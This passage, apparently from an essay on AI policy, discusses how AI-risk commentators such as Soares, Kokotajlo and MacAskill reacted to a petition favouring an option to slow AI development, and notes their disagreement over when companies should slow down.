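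The reaction from people who could not sign is better evidence that the agreement extended beyond the companies. Soares called the petition progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published revised forecasts that put a higher probability on humanity choosing a safer path, largely because of the petition. MacAskill had already said he wanted the option to slow down. The three disagree about how likely disaster is and how much to do about it, but all favour having some way to slow AI development.

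That agreement is narrower than a shared strategy, and it leaves open the hardest question, which is when companies should slow down. Irving wanted them to stop at once, Mowshowitz wanted to get ready, and Hadfield saw no danger in the present pace. A future petition could test how far the agreement goes by proposing an answer and letting people outside the companies sign.
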